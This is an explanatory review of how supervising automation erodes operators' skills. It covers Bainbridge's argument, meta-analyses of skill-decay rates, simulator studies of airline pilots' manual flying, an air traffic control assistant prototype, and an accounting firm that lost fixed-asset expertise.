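# Skill decay in supervisory work under automation, and adaptive delegation as a remedy

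## What is supervisory work, and how can automation weaken the people who do it?

In supervisory work, a person monitors, directs and can override an automated system that does most of the task. Airline pilots do this for long stretches of a flight, as do operators of chemical plants and power stations. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people interact with equipment, have worried about this kind of work for decades because a machine that does the routine part of a job also removes practice that the person may need when the machine fails.

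An en-route air traffic controller, for example, looks after aircraft flying between airports within a block of airspace called a sector. Her main duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. She also does many routine tasks, such as telling a pilot to change the transponder code that identifies the aircraft on radar, assigning a standard arrival route, passing on weather, and agreeing with the next sector how a flight will cross the boundary. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a prototype assistant for these routine tasks. It can remind the controller of a pending code change or prepare a handover for her to confirm. In its most active mode, it moves a task onto its own list and notifies her, and she can take the task back. In every mode,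 the controller handles separation, conflict detection and emergencies.

Suppose a mature version of such an assistant has handled the routine work in one sector for several years, and on a busy afternoon it stops. A dozen half-finished tasks return to the controller at once. One flight is close to the boundary, and nobody has contacted the next sector. She notices late and handles the call badly.

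When someone who was monitoring instead of controlling takes over slowly or poorly, researchers call it the *out-of-the-loop problem*. It can have several causes. The controller may have lost a skill through lack of practice, which is *skill decay*. If a tool or work arrangement removed the practice, as the assistant did here, the decay is also *deskilling*. Or her skill may be intact but her *situation awareness* poor, meaning she did not know what was happening, what it meant or what was likely to happen next. She may have seen the flight marked as handled on the assistant's list and believed it. That would be *automation bias*, which is following an automated aid's wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag. And if she trained after the assistant arrived, she may never have learned to coordinate a handover by herself, which is called *never-skilling*.

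### What the supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was writing about supervisory control in the 1960s. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the office comparison behind the term. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. A supervisory controller is a person in the manager's role, with a computer in place of the staff.

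In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by reading its sensors, acting on the process and reading the sensors again. An autopilot holding an altitude is an example. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense, which includes a computer that only processes raw data for display, or that expands a short command into many detailed actions without using the results to correct itself. They point out that the person at the screen may be unable to tell which kind of computer is at work, since in both cases she sees and acts only through it. The broad sense is better for studying skill, because a controller can lose practice even when an assistant only prepares her work and is not autonomous.

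A supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from experience to plan better. Sheridan's short note *Automation* lists six steps because it counts diagnosing problems separately. Monitoring and adjusting recur at short intervals, while lessons from experience inform the next plan only after long ones. When the automation works well, the supervisor may do nothing but monitor for hours and rarely needs to diagnose problems or intervene, though these tasks are much of the reason for keeping a person there.

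*Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "formerly" implies that someone once knew how to do the job, which is true of the first generation of supervisors but may not be true of the second.

Which function the machine takes over also makes a difference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort the candidates into four:

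- **Acquiring information.** The assistant collects the flights that have entered the sector and the tasks still pending for each.
- **Analysing it.** It estimates how much traffic and how many routine tasks the next few minutes will bring.
- **Deciding.** It selects an arrival route and recommends it.
- **Acting.** It carries the chosen step out.

A designer can automate each of these four functions to a different degree, and automating each one affects a different skill. A controller whose assistant only carries out her decisions still has to scan the traffic, work out what it means and choose what to do. If the assistant gathers and analyses the information and leaves her the final choice, she may still make decisions every day but lose the habit of finding out for herself what they depend on. An organisation that looks only at who makes the decisions would miss this loss.

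The same four headings apply to office work. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, apply them to business software, where a dashboard presents information, a program finds patterns in it and a decision tool makes recommendations. They include skill decay among the long-term effects on people that the human-factors literature describes. They also warn that this literature deals mostly with hand-and-eye tasks, often in emergencies, and caution against assuming that all its lessons from settings such as cockpits apply to office work.

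The division of work between person and machine can also change. In *adaptive automation*, the system reassigns tasks while the work is under way, whereas in *adaptable automation* the operator does. *Adaptive delegation*, the remedy discussed in the newer literature on this subject, moves individual tasks between person and machine by rules that respond to demand, performance or the operator's state.

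### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of how automation weakens its supervisors is five pages long. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote as a psychologist at University College London, mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument has roughly this form:

1. Automation takes over the work that designers know how to specify, which is mostly the routine work, and leaves the rest to a person.
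2. Doing the routine work maintains the skills of control and diagnosis.
3. Doing it also keeps the person's knowledge of the current state up to date.
4. Watching a machine do the work is a poor substitute on both counts.
5. The person has to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, and such cases demand more skill than usual.

It follows that automation hands the hardest cases to someone it has made less ready for them.

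Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable, automates whatever he can, and leaves the operator the tasks he could not think how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. This comes from a habit of designers, and a team can instead choose deliberately which tasks to leave, as Veyrié and colleagues did. Their assistant, CODA, may take a task only if, among other conditions, the task has no direct bearing on separation and the controller can see, interrupt and reverse what the assistant does. A controller working with CODA would still resolve conflicts between aircraft every day, so she would keep her practice in the most dangerous part of the job but lose practice in the routine work around it.

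Bainbridge gives separate reasons why routine work maintains manual and cognitive skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles quickly. Without practice, his control of gain and timing (how large a correction to make, and when) deteriorates, so a former expert who takes over may set the process swinging around its target. He has to wait for feedback before each move, and he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last correction. His extra corrections add to his workload at the worst time. On the cognitive side, people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they develop the knowledge needed to devise new strategies only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises therefore does little good. Experiments are needed to measure how fast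 particular skills fade, because Bainbridge gives no rates.

She adds that the supervisors of her day were mostly former manual operators, and that automated plants relied on the skills they had gained in that earlier work. Later supervisors would not have that experience.

Knowledge of a process's current state differs from skill, and an operator can lack it after ten minutes away from the controls. Operators in control remember the predictions and decisions they have already made about the process and use them to interpret new data. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must intervene at once does not have that time and has to rely on minimal information.

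Bainbridge thinks supervisors cannot stay ready simply by watching closely. People cannot keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens, and making them keep a log does not help much, since they can write numbers down without taking them in. A more basic problem is that if the organisation installed the computer because it judges faster and on more factors than a person can, the supervisor cannot check its decisions as they happen. He can judge only whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear how far his opinion can be trusted. Bainbridge also repeats a story about an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. She describes pure monitoring as a very boring and very responsible job that gives no chance to acquire or keep the qualities the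 responsibility requires.

The argument has limits, some of which Bainbridge notes herself. If a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, the system should shut itself down, and no one needs to take over. If a failure runs its course within seconds, even a skilled person can't respond in time, so the system needs reliable automatic protection. The argument therefore applies when someone must keep a process going, such as the flight of an aircraft, and failures are slow enough for a person to intervene. Much supervisory work meets these conditions, though by no means all of it.

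The weakest part of Bainbridge's argument is probably the assumption that routine work gives operators the practice they need in an emergency. An operator can run a plant by hand for twenty years without meeting a fault that nobody foresaw. Bainbridge more or less concedes this when she says that no one can simulate an unknown fault and written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so training has to teach general strategies. Daily control does seem to teach operators how the process normally responds, which helps them notice an abnormal response. On that reading, her case that automation weakens operators is strong for control skills and knowledge of the current state, but much weaker for diagnosing rare faults, which manual operators also seldom practised. She does not measure the loss in any of the three.

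### Four failures that look alike

An investigator who has only the recording of the flight at the sector boundary sees a late, clumsy handover. Decayed skill, lost situation awareness, automation bias and never-skilling could each have caused it, and telling them apart requires tests.

The most useful test is a new, unaided one after a full briefing. The controller is told everything about the traffic that a colleague going off shift would tell her, then coordinates a similar set of handovers in a simulator with the assistant switched off. This measures her unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the automation. If she still does badly, she lacks the skill. If she does well, she had the skill all along, and the trouble that afternoon came from what she knew about the traffic or from her reliance on the assistant.

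When a supervisor lacks a skill, she may have lost it or never learned it, and a single test cannot show which. The investigator also needs an earlier record, such as a licensing check or a simulator score from when she worked without the assistant. If she once met the standard and now falls short, her skill has decayed. If she trained with the assistant from the start and has no unaided score that met the standard, never-skilling is more likely. Where no records survive, the speed of relearning gives weaker evidence, since someone recovering a skill would ordinarily need fewer sessions than someone learning it for the first time. To attribute the decay to the assistant, the investigator would also have to compare her with colleagues who worked without it over the same years, because long leave or a transfer to other duties can produce the same drop.

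Situation awareness should be tested while the controller is monitoring traffic with the assistant running normally. An examiner stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks her which flights are in the sector, which of them need something from her and what will happen at the boundary in the next few minutes. If she answers wrongly but manages handovers well in an unaided run after a briefing, that suggests she has lost awareness but kept her skill. However, keeping track of traffic is also a skill that can decay. A briefing informs her only at the start, so it is worth repeating the questions some way into the unaided run. If she began well informed but has lost track of the traffic by then, her lost awareness is a symptom of lost skill.

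Automation bias cannot appear when the assistant is switched off, so a test for it has to make the assistant wrong on purpose. For instance, the assistant could mark a handover as complete when it is not, while the contrary evidence stays on the screen. The controller also works a matched case without the false mark. If she catches the problem unaided but misses it when the mark is present, she has the skill and is deferring to the machine. Asking her about that flight just before the false mark appears helps rule out the possibility that she simply did not know the traffic. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Bias should therefore vary with the aid and its reputation, whereas skill decay should show up whichever aid is switched off.

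More than one of these tests may come out positive. Bainbridge's former expert is busy correcting his own overcorrections and has less attention for the state of the plant, so decayed skill can cause a loss of awareness within minutes. The choice of test also limits what a study can find. Scores collected with the aid on measure the person and the aid together, so they can stay high for years while unaided performance falls.

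## How fast do unused skills fade?

Bainbridge gave no rates for the decline she described. Psychologists had been measuring such rates since the early twentieth century, mostly by training people on a task, testing them when training ended, and testing them again after a period away from the task. They measured decay as the drop in performance between the two tests.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results on skill loss from just over fifty articles and analysed 178 of them after removing outliers. Most came from laboratories. Scores for typing and for landing a simulated spacecraft aren't directly comparable, so they expressed every drop in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores ordinarily spread. People tested again within a day had lost almost nothing. Those tested after more than a year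 had lost about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (the paper's abstract and results table disagree).

A drop of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average person below roughly 92 per cent of the scores people had at the end of training. Standard deviations do not convert into a percentage of skill lost, so this does not mean that she works at 92 per cent of her old level, although Arthur and colleagues put it that way at one point.

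The average loss does not grow steadily between those two ends. It was already about 1.0 after one to seven days and 1.5 in the second week, yet only 0.65 between one and three months. The lower figure reflects the different studies and tasks in each time band, not a recovery of skill. More than half of the results concern gaps of a week or less, and only three concern gaps of over a year. The pooled figures are good evidence that people lose more skill over longer gaps, but poor evidence of how much they lose by a given time.

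Skill loss also varied with the kind of task. Averaged over all gaps, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which involve perceiving, solving problems and deciding, and 0.75 on physical ones. They lost 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. These results are a concern for supervisory work, where the person's remaining job is largely to notice, diagnose and decide correctly. Arthur and colleagues had too few results to separate the effects of these features from each other or from the length of the gap, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their exact size.

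### A larger count, and a slower start

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled far more data, 1,344 results from 457 reports, and treated the time without use as a continuous quantity instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations each month, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and about 13 months for speed.

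The two meta-analyses disagree most about the first weeks. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the later article, fits a straight line to the accuracy results. The line implies a loss of about 0.27 standard deviations after one week, compared with 1.0 in Arthur and colleagues' review. By twelve months the implied loss is 1.18, close to the older figures. The difference is probably due in part to which tasks each review included. The older review included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, while Tatel and Ackerman included only skills that involve bodily movement, such as stitching a wound or steering a vehicle. Their slower rates therefore apply better to a controller's handling of her equipment than to her judgement about traffic.

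The length of time without practice predicts rather little about how much a skill fades. In Tatel's analysis, it accounted for about 14 per cent of the real variation among accuracy results and about 5 per cent among speed results. A monthly decay rate is an average across very different tasks, so it could be badly wrong for planning practice on a particular task.

Studies of working professionals would be a better guide, but most are in medicine. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020), in *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, looked for research published since 2010 and found 40 suitable articles, 39 of them medical and one on aviation. In most, competence fell over time. Novices who did not practise after their first training declined faster than both novices who did and people with some prior experience.

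### What slows the loss

Vlasblom and colleagues name four influences on skill retention: the quality of the initial training, later practice or refreshers, personal factors, and the complexity of the task. Trainers have the most control over the first two.

Initial training can be strengthened by *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to get a procedure right, five more amount to 50 per cent overlearning. Earlier reviewers regarded overlearning as the most important influence on retention. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but they had a reported degree of overlearning for just 30 of their results, and the degrees hardly varied. They also doubt that overlearning differs from ordinary learning. People go on learning after their first faultless attempt, so the extra practice may simply make them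 more skilled by the time they stop practising.

Practice during the gap has clearer support. Tatel found that accuracy fell more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had occasional chances to perform the task, but speed did not benefit. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, tested refreshers on work that resembles a plant operator's. They ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students, who spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. In the first experiment, students had to complete 13 steps in a fixed order within three minutes. A week later, some students had a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant again without help.

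Between the end of training and the later test, average purified output fell from 337 litres to 83 among students who had no refresher, and from 329 to 207 among those who had practised the start-up again in the second week. The share of steps students got wrong rose from 11 to 53 per cent without a refresher, and from 20 to 26 per cent with one.

These drops look steeper than they should because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts at the end of training with a single first attempt two weeks later. They made the same comparison for every group, however, so the advantage of practising stands. A second group ran the start-up once in the second week, under test conditions. Research on verbal learning suggests that such a test preserves memory better than further study does, but here the test group did no better than the practice group, and did worse on some measures.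 The comparison was uneven, since the practice group ran the start-up four times with a manual at hand.

Retention also depends on how closely the later test resembles the training. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 standard deviations when training and test took place under the same conditions, and 2.07 when the conditions differed. The second figure comes from only four results, so its size means little, but the direction fits a well-known finding that people recall things more easily among the cues that were present when they learned them. A practice device needs to demand the same performance as the real equipment, but it need not look the same. A controller who may have to take over a dozen half-finished tasks should therefore practice doing that.

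Evidence is mixed on whether people retain simple tasks better. Frank and Kluge's other two experiments used more complicated start-up procedures. In one, the last steps depended on a temperature reading; in the other, students ran a second sequence alongside the first. Without a refresher, output fell by about 75 per cent on the fixed sequence, 95 per cent on the branching one and 91 per cent on the parallel one. This suggests that simpler procedures are retained better, at least when they are learned in an afternoon. Yet Tatel found that performance on complex tasks held up somewhat *better* over time, most clearly when scores combined speed and accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also links complex tasks with only modest decay.

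The two sides may be talking about different things. Most of Tatel's mixed scores came from medical and dental tasks, whose learners may have trained harder and cared more than students at a simulator. Each step of a complicated task can also remind the person of the next, while a short list of arbitrary settings gives no such help. On Frank and Kluge's evidence, it is sensible to remove needless branches from an emergency procedure, but not to assume that a skill is safe from decay because it is simple.

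### Relearning, and the emergency that leaves no time for it

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes an early investigator, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped typing for a little more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another typist tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was past eighty. Learners in these early studies typically could not match their old level at the first attempt, but they regained it in less time than it had first taken them to reach.

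Frank and Kluge explain this with a theory from the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, which holds that a well-learned skill stays in long-term memory but becomes harder to access, partly because newer knowledge competes with it. Relearning restores access to a skill the person still has, so a few attempts may be enough.

Frank and Kluge had their students start the plant five times in the final session, but they judged retention by the first attempt alone, which is the only one an operator would get in an emergency. Fast relearning helps an organisation that knows in advance when the skill will be needed, as when a controller returns from long leave or a plant plans to switch its automation off for maintenance. It does little for a controller whose assistant stops working unexpectedly on a busy afternoon.

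The same difficulty affects organisations that plan to retrain people once the automation has failed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example in which staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs one unit of capability throughout must start with 1.372 units (1/0.9³), because capability shrinks three times before the training takes effect. If it starts with only one unit, it will fall short in the next period, even if it begins training immediately.

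### How long a gap is safe?

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a controller's proficiency falls by 5 per cent of its current value each month without practice, and that her employer requires at least 80 per cent of the level she had after training. After *t* months she has 0.95 to the power *t* of that level. The longest safe gap is the *t* at which this reaches 0.8:

*t* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.95 ≈ 4.4 months

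The answer is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Loss per month | Longest gap if the standard is 80 per cent | Longest gap if the standard is 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 11.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 5 per cent | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 2.1 months | 1.0 month |

The rates are invented, but they roughly match Tatel and Ackerman's results. They found that half the gain from training is lost after 13 months for speed and 6.5 months for accuracy. At a steady proportional rate, that is a loss of about 5 per cent a month for speed and 10 per cent for accuracy. The comparison is inexact because they measured gains from training, not total proficiency, and fitted a straight line, not a constant proportional decline.

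A steady rate also leaves out the quick early drop that both meta-analyses found. If the controller loses 10 per cent in the first few days and 5 per cent a month after that, her safe gap shrinks from 4.4 months to 2.3. Overlearning lengthens the gap. If extra practice had first taken her to 110 per cent of the usual trained level, and there were no early drop, she would have 6.2 months.

The different skills in her job fade at different rates. Suppose she loses 2 per cent a month on operating the radio and display, 5 per cent on coordinating handovers, and 10 per cent on working out why a flight is not where it should be. If she practises everything every 4.4 months, the first skill stays well above the limit, the second just meets it, and the third falls to 63 per cent before she practises again. If a rule sets one interval for a whole job, as some legal practice requirements do, the interval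 must be short enough for the skill that fades fastest, or that skill will sometimes be below standard.

An employer would have to test its own controllers on each skill to replace the invented rates with measured ones. Researchers have barely started on this. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone) describes a preliminary study of how to measure the decay, with five military controllers in a training simulator.

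A more basic reason to be careful with these rates is that most of the experiments measured complete non-use. Arthur and colleagues even excluded any study in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap. A supervisor sees the task done every day. If she works out what she would do before the machine acts, she is rehearsing, and the pooled figures might overstate how fast her skill fades.

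Frank and Kluge's third kind of refresher gives some idea of how well thinking through a task preserves the skill of doing it. Students put the steps in order and looked for errors in a written sequence, but did not run the plant. On the fixed sequence they later averaged 113 litres, against 83 for students with no refresher, and on the parallel one 157 against 44. On the branching start-up they produced almost nothing. These students were also working through set exercises, which involves much more than watching a screen on which everything is going well. A supervisor who only watches may keep very little of her skill, and if her new routine of managing the automation competes in memory with the old manual one, she could even do worse than someone who had been away. To find out, researchers have to test people who supervise automation for a living with the automation switched off.

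## Do operators of conventional automation lose skill on the job?

Researchers have run this kind of test mainly on airline pilots, whose employers own simulators that record how accurately they fly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers (seconds-in-command). The pilots flew regularly, averaging 623 hours in the previous year and almost 18,000 over their careers.

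Most of the pilots lacked practice without the automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, but only two also switched off the flight director, which calculates the control movements needed and displays them. None practised navigating by radio beacon, an older method that the flight management computer has largely replaced.

Each pilot spent about five hours in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, flying into Memphis, where most had never landed. A second pilot, who worked with the researchers, carried out whatever the participant delegated but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

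### Hand-flying survives better than keeping track

Casner and colleagues tested hand-flying by taking the automation away in stages. They counted an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots off an assigned speed, more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude, or far enough off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. On the arrival into Memphis, with all the automation on, the pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments and 1 of 48 altitude assignments. With both the autopilot and the flight director off, they missed 7 speed assignments and 5 altitude assignments. The difference was not statistically significant.

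The pilots did worse with more automation in one phase, the missed approach, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 when they flew without them. A loss of manual flying skill can't explain that difference. Casner and colleagues had already suspected, from the arrival figures, that the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of it caused trouble when the autopilot was off.

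The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach by radio beacon and paper chart, and only one of the 16 did so without a significant error. They still knew how to work the equipment, since 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 found their way to it. But later, four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. To avoid these mistakes, a pilot has to keep checking the chart, work out where the aircraft is and decide what comes next. The flight management computer and its map display normally do most of this.

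The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the crew of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed from the assignment or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
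| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed wrong on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

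This pattern agrees with Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive tasks suffered more than physical ones when skills went completely unused. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so their results show a weakness but don't strictly establish a loss. Loss is the likelier explanation for navigation, because all 16 pilots remembered considerable training with radio beacons. It is less clear for fault diagnosis, because pilots of older aircraft also seldom met a total airspeed failure, and nobody knows how they would have done on the same test.

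Casner and colleagues also wanted to know whether pilots can keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76).

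Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill to do its work themselves. They may be right, but a pilot who is inattentive by temperament, or was tired that day, would also daydream more and make more mistakes without having lost any skill. With only 16 people in the sample, a measured correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

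### A finer measure of flying

A pilot can stay within 300 feet of her altitude and still fly less precisely than she used to. German researchers led by Andreas Haslbeck looked for this smaller loss of skill. They used the instrument landing system, which guides an aircraft to the runway with two radio beams, the localizer for left and right and the glide slope for up and down. The cockpit display shows the aircraft's deviation from each beam in units called dots, and licensing standards allow at most one dot.

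*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one European airline. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and put the test on their duty rosters, whereas Casner's pilots were volunteers. Pilots who volunteer for a test of hand-flying may well be the ones who are good at it. Late in a simulated night flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to land by hand.

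Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the licensing limits, compared with two of the 30 first officers. Counts this small are only suggestive, but the captains' typical error was also more than twice as large on both beams, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The captains also varied more, and some flew as well as the first officers.

However, the captains were also 20 years older on average, and 20 years further from flight school. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, dealt with part of this problem by testing 126 pilots in four groups, so that each fleet supplied both captains and first officers. The 57 pilots from the earlier paper probably make up part of this sample, so the two results do not count as independent evidence. These were the group averages:

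| Group | Age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 3.5 | 24 |

The strongest predictor of precision was the fleet, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. If age or time since flight school were the main cause of skill loss, the captains in both fleets should have flown worst. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school or total flying hours did.

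An earlier study by Ebbatson had similar results. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, it found that flying in the few weeks before the test influenced manual performance more than a pilot's total career flying hours. Ebbatson expected a stronger effect in long-haul pilots and suggested repeating the study with them.

In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) reanalysed the data from the 126 pilots to see how they had flown. This was not a replication, and they recommend repeating the study at another airline. They distinguish pilots who keep correcting towards the beam from pilots who accept a small, steady offset. Long-haul pilots accepted the offset more often, which raises the possibility that they could fly more precisely but chose not to make the effort.

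The figures suggest that this is not the full explanation. In the most demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet, the short-haul pilots who kept correcting had a typical localizer error of 0.12 dots, compared with 0.24 for long-haul pilots who flew in the same style. The long-haul pilots also moved the stick more, and they more often moved it in two directions at once, which instructors of these aircraft discourage.

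### Why the pilot studies seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots keep their hand-flying skills reasonably well, while Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that these skills erode. The conclusions are closer than they sound because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured deviations of a fraction of a dot. An average deviation of 0.24 dots is twice as large as 0.12 but still well within the limit of one dot. A long-haul pilot could have deviated as much as those in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study and still passed most of Casner's tests. Casner and colleagues also report some rustiness, and think that hand-flying without the flight director deserves more practice.

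Even a precise measure of the flight path may not show a change in how the pilot flies. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar describe other work by Ebbatson's group in which pilots flew an approach with either even or uneven engine thrust. The pilots kept to the path about equally well but used the controls quite differently. A rusty pilot may similarly hold the path by working harder, with less attention to spare for the radio or a warning light, and neither team's accuracy scores would show this.

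The worst result for hand-flying comes from an American study by Gillen. Haslbeck and colleagues report that his pilots flew below certification standard and overrated their own skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes what appears to be the same study, with a sample of 30 US airline pilots who averaged about seven years in their aircraft and seat. They flew basic instrument manoeuvres during their regular training, without a briefing beforehand. The lack of a briefing makes the test more like a real failure, but also harder than the check flight for which the standard was written. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who fly by hand every day, so one can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to automation.

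Incident reports give a different impression. Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared reports that pilots had sent to a confidential NASA system about badly stabilised approaches flown by hand. Reports from pilots of traditional cockpits did not differ significantly from those of pilots in highly automated ones. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because pilots choose whether to file a report, and a pilot with poor skills who never gets into trouble files none.

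### Practice or automation?

The German studies link recent practice to precise flying, but they do not show that automation caused the imprecision. Both fleets fly highly automated Airbus aircraft with very similar cockpits. The long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are longer, and they would land just as rarely without an autopilot. The comparison is therefore evidence about infrequent practice. To attribute the imprecision to automation, one must also show that automation removes practice pilots would otherwise get. This is plausible for the hours between take-off and landing, but these studies do not test it.

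The long-haul A340 is also more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, responds less nimbly and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and Hoermann assume that pilots can fly them with similar precision. But Haslbeck and colleagues concede that, for stick movements, they cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aircraft. A fairer comparison would test both groups in the same simulator, or follow pilots as they move from one fleet to the other.

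Pilots' skill could also affect how much they practise. Where pilots can choose when to switch the autopilot off, those who are good at flying by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it. This objection applies to Ebbatson's correlation, but less to the fleet comparison, since long-haul pilots have little control over how many landings they are rostered to fly.

An older study by Veillette comes closer to the question by comparing pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots who were not. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the first group strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand. But the pilots' careers and airlines, rather than random assignment, had determined which cockpits they flew. To establish the cause, researchers would have to teach people a task such as planning a flight by hand, give a randomly chosen half of them an automated planner for some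 weeks, and then test everyone without it. The pilot studies described here are correlational on this point.

### Controllers and plant operators

The evidence from air traffic control is mostly warnings and interviews, and the small study by ten Hove and colleagues cannot show whether automation causes skill decay. The evidence from process control is not much stronger, because Bainbridge took no measurements and the students in Frank and Kluge's study had no automation to supervise.

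The pilot results apply only partly to controllers. Controllers don't fly by hand, so the argument over fractions of a dot is hardly relevant to them. The navigation errors are more relevant. When a controller's automated assistant stops, she must work out how far each handover has got and what it needs next, which is similar to the task in which Casner's pilots lost their place. This similarity is a reason to test controllers, but results from 16 pilots can't predict how controllers would perform.

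### An accounting firm that had to relearn its own work

The fullest account of people losing a skill to conventional automation is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm, which they call AccComp. They set out to ask about automation in general and found out by accident that several experienced accountants could no longer do part of their job.

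That part was managing fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery, whose value a company writes down over the years. In AccComp's country, the amount written down in the accounts can differ from the amount in the tax return, and accountants must track the difference. If they neglect it for several years, it grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing.

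In 2008 the firm bought specialised software for this work. It followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, as the University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) explains. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method. The software calculated the rest, incorporated changes in the law and produced a report in the tax office's format. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask.

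The software also worked, and queries from the tax office, once a routine part of the job, nearly stopped. The accountants had good reason to trust it, and they spent the time it saved on other work. But to answer a query, someone had to trace where the figures came from, and this was now seldom necessary.

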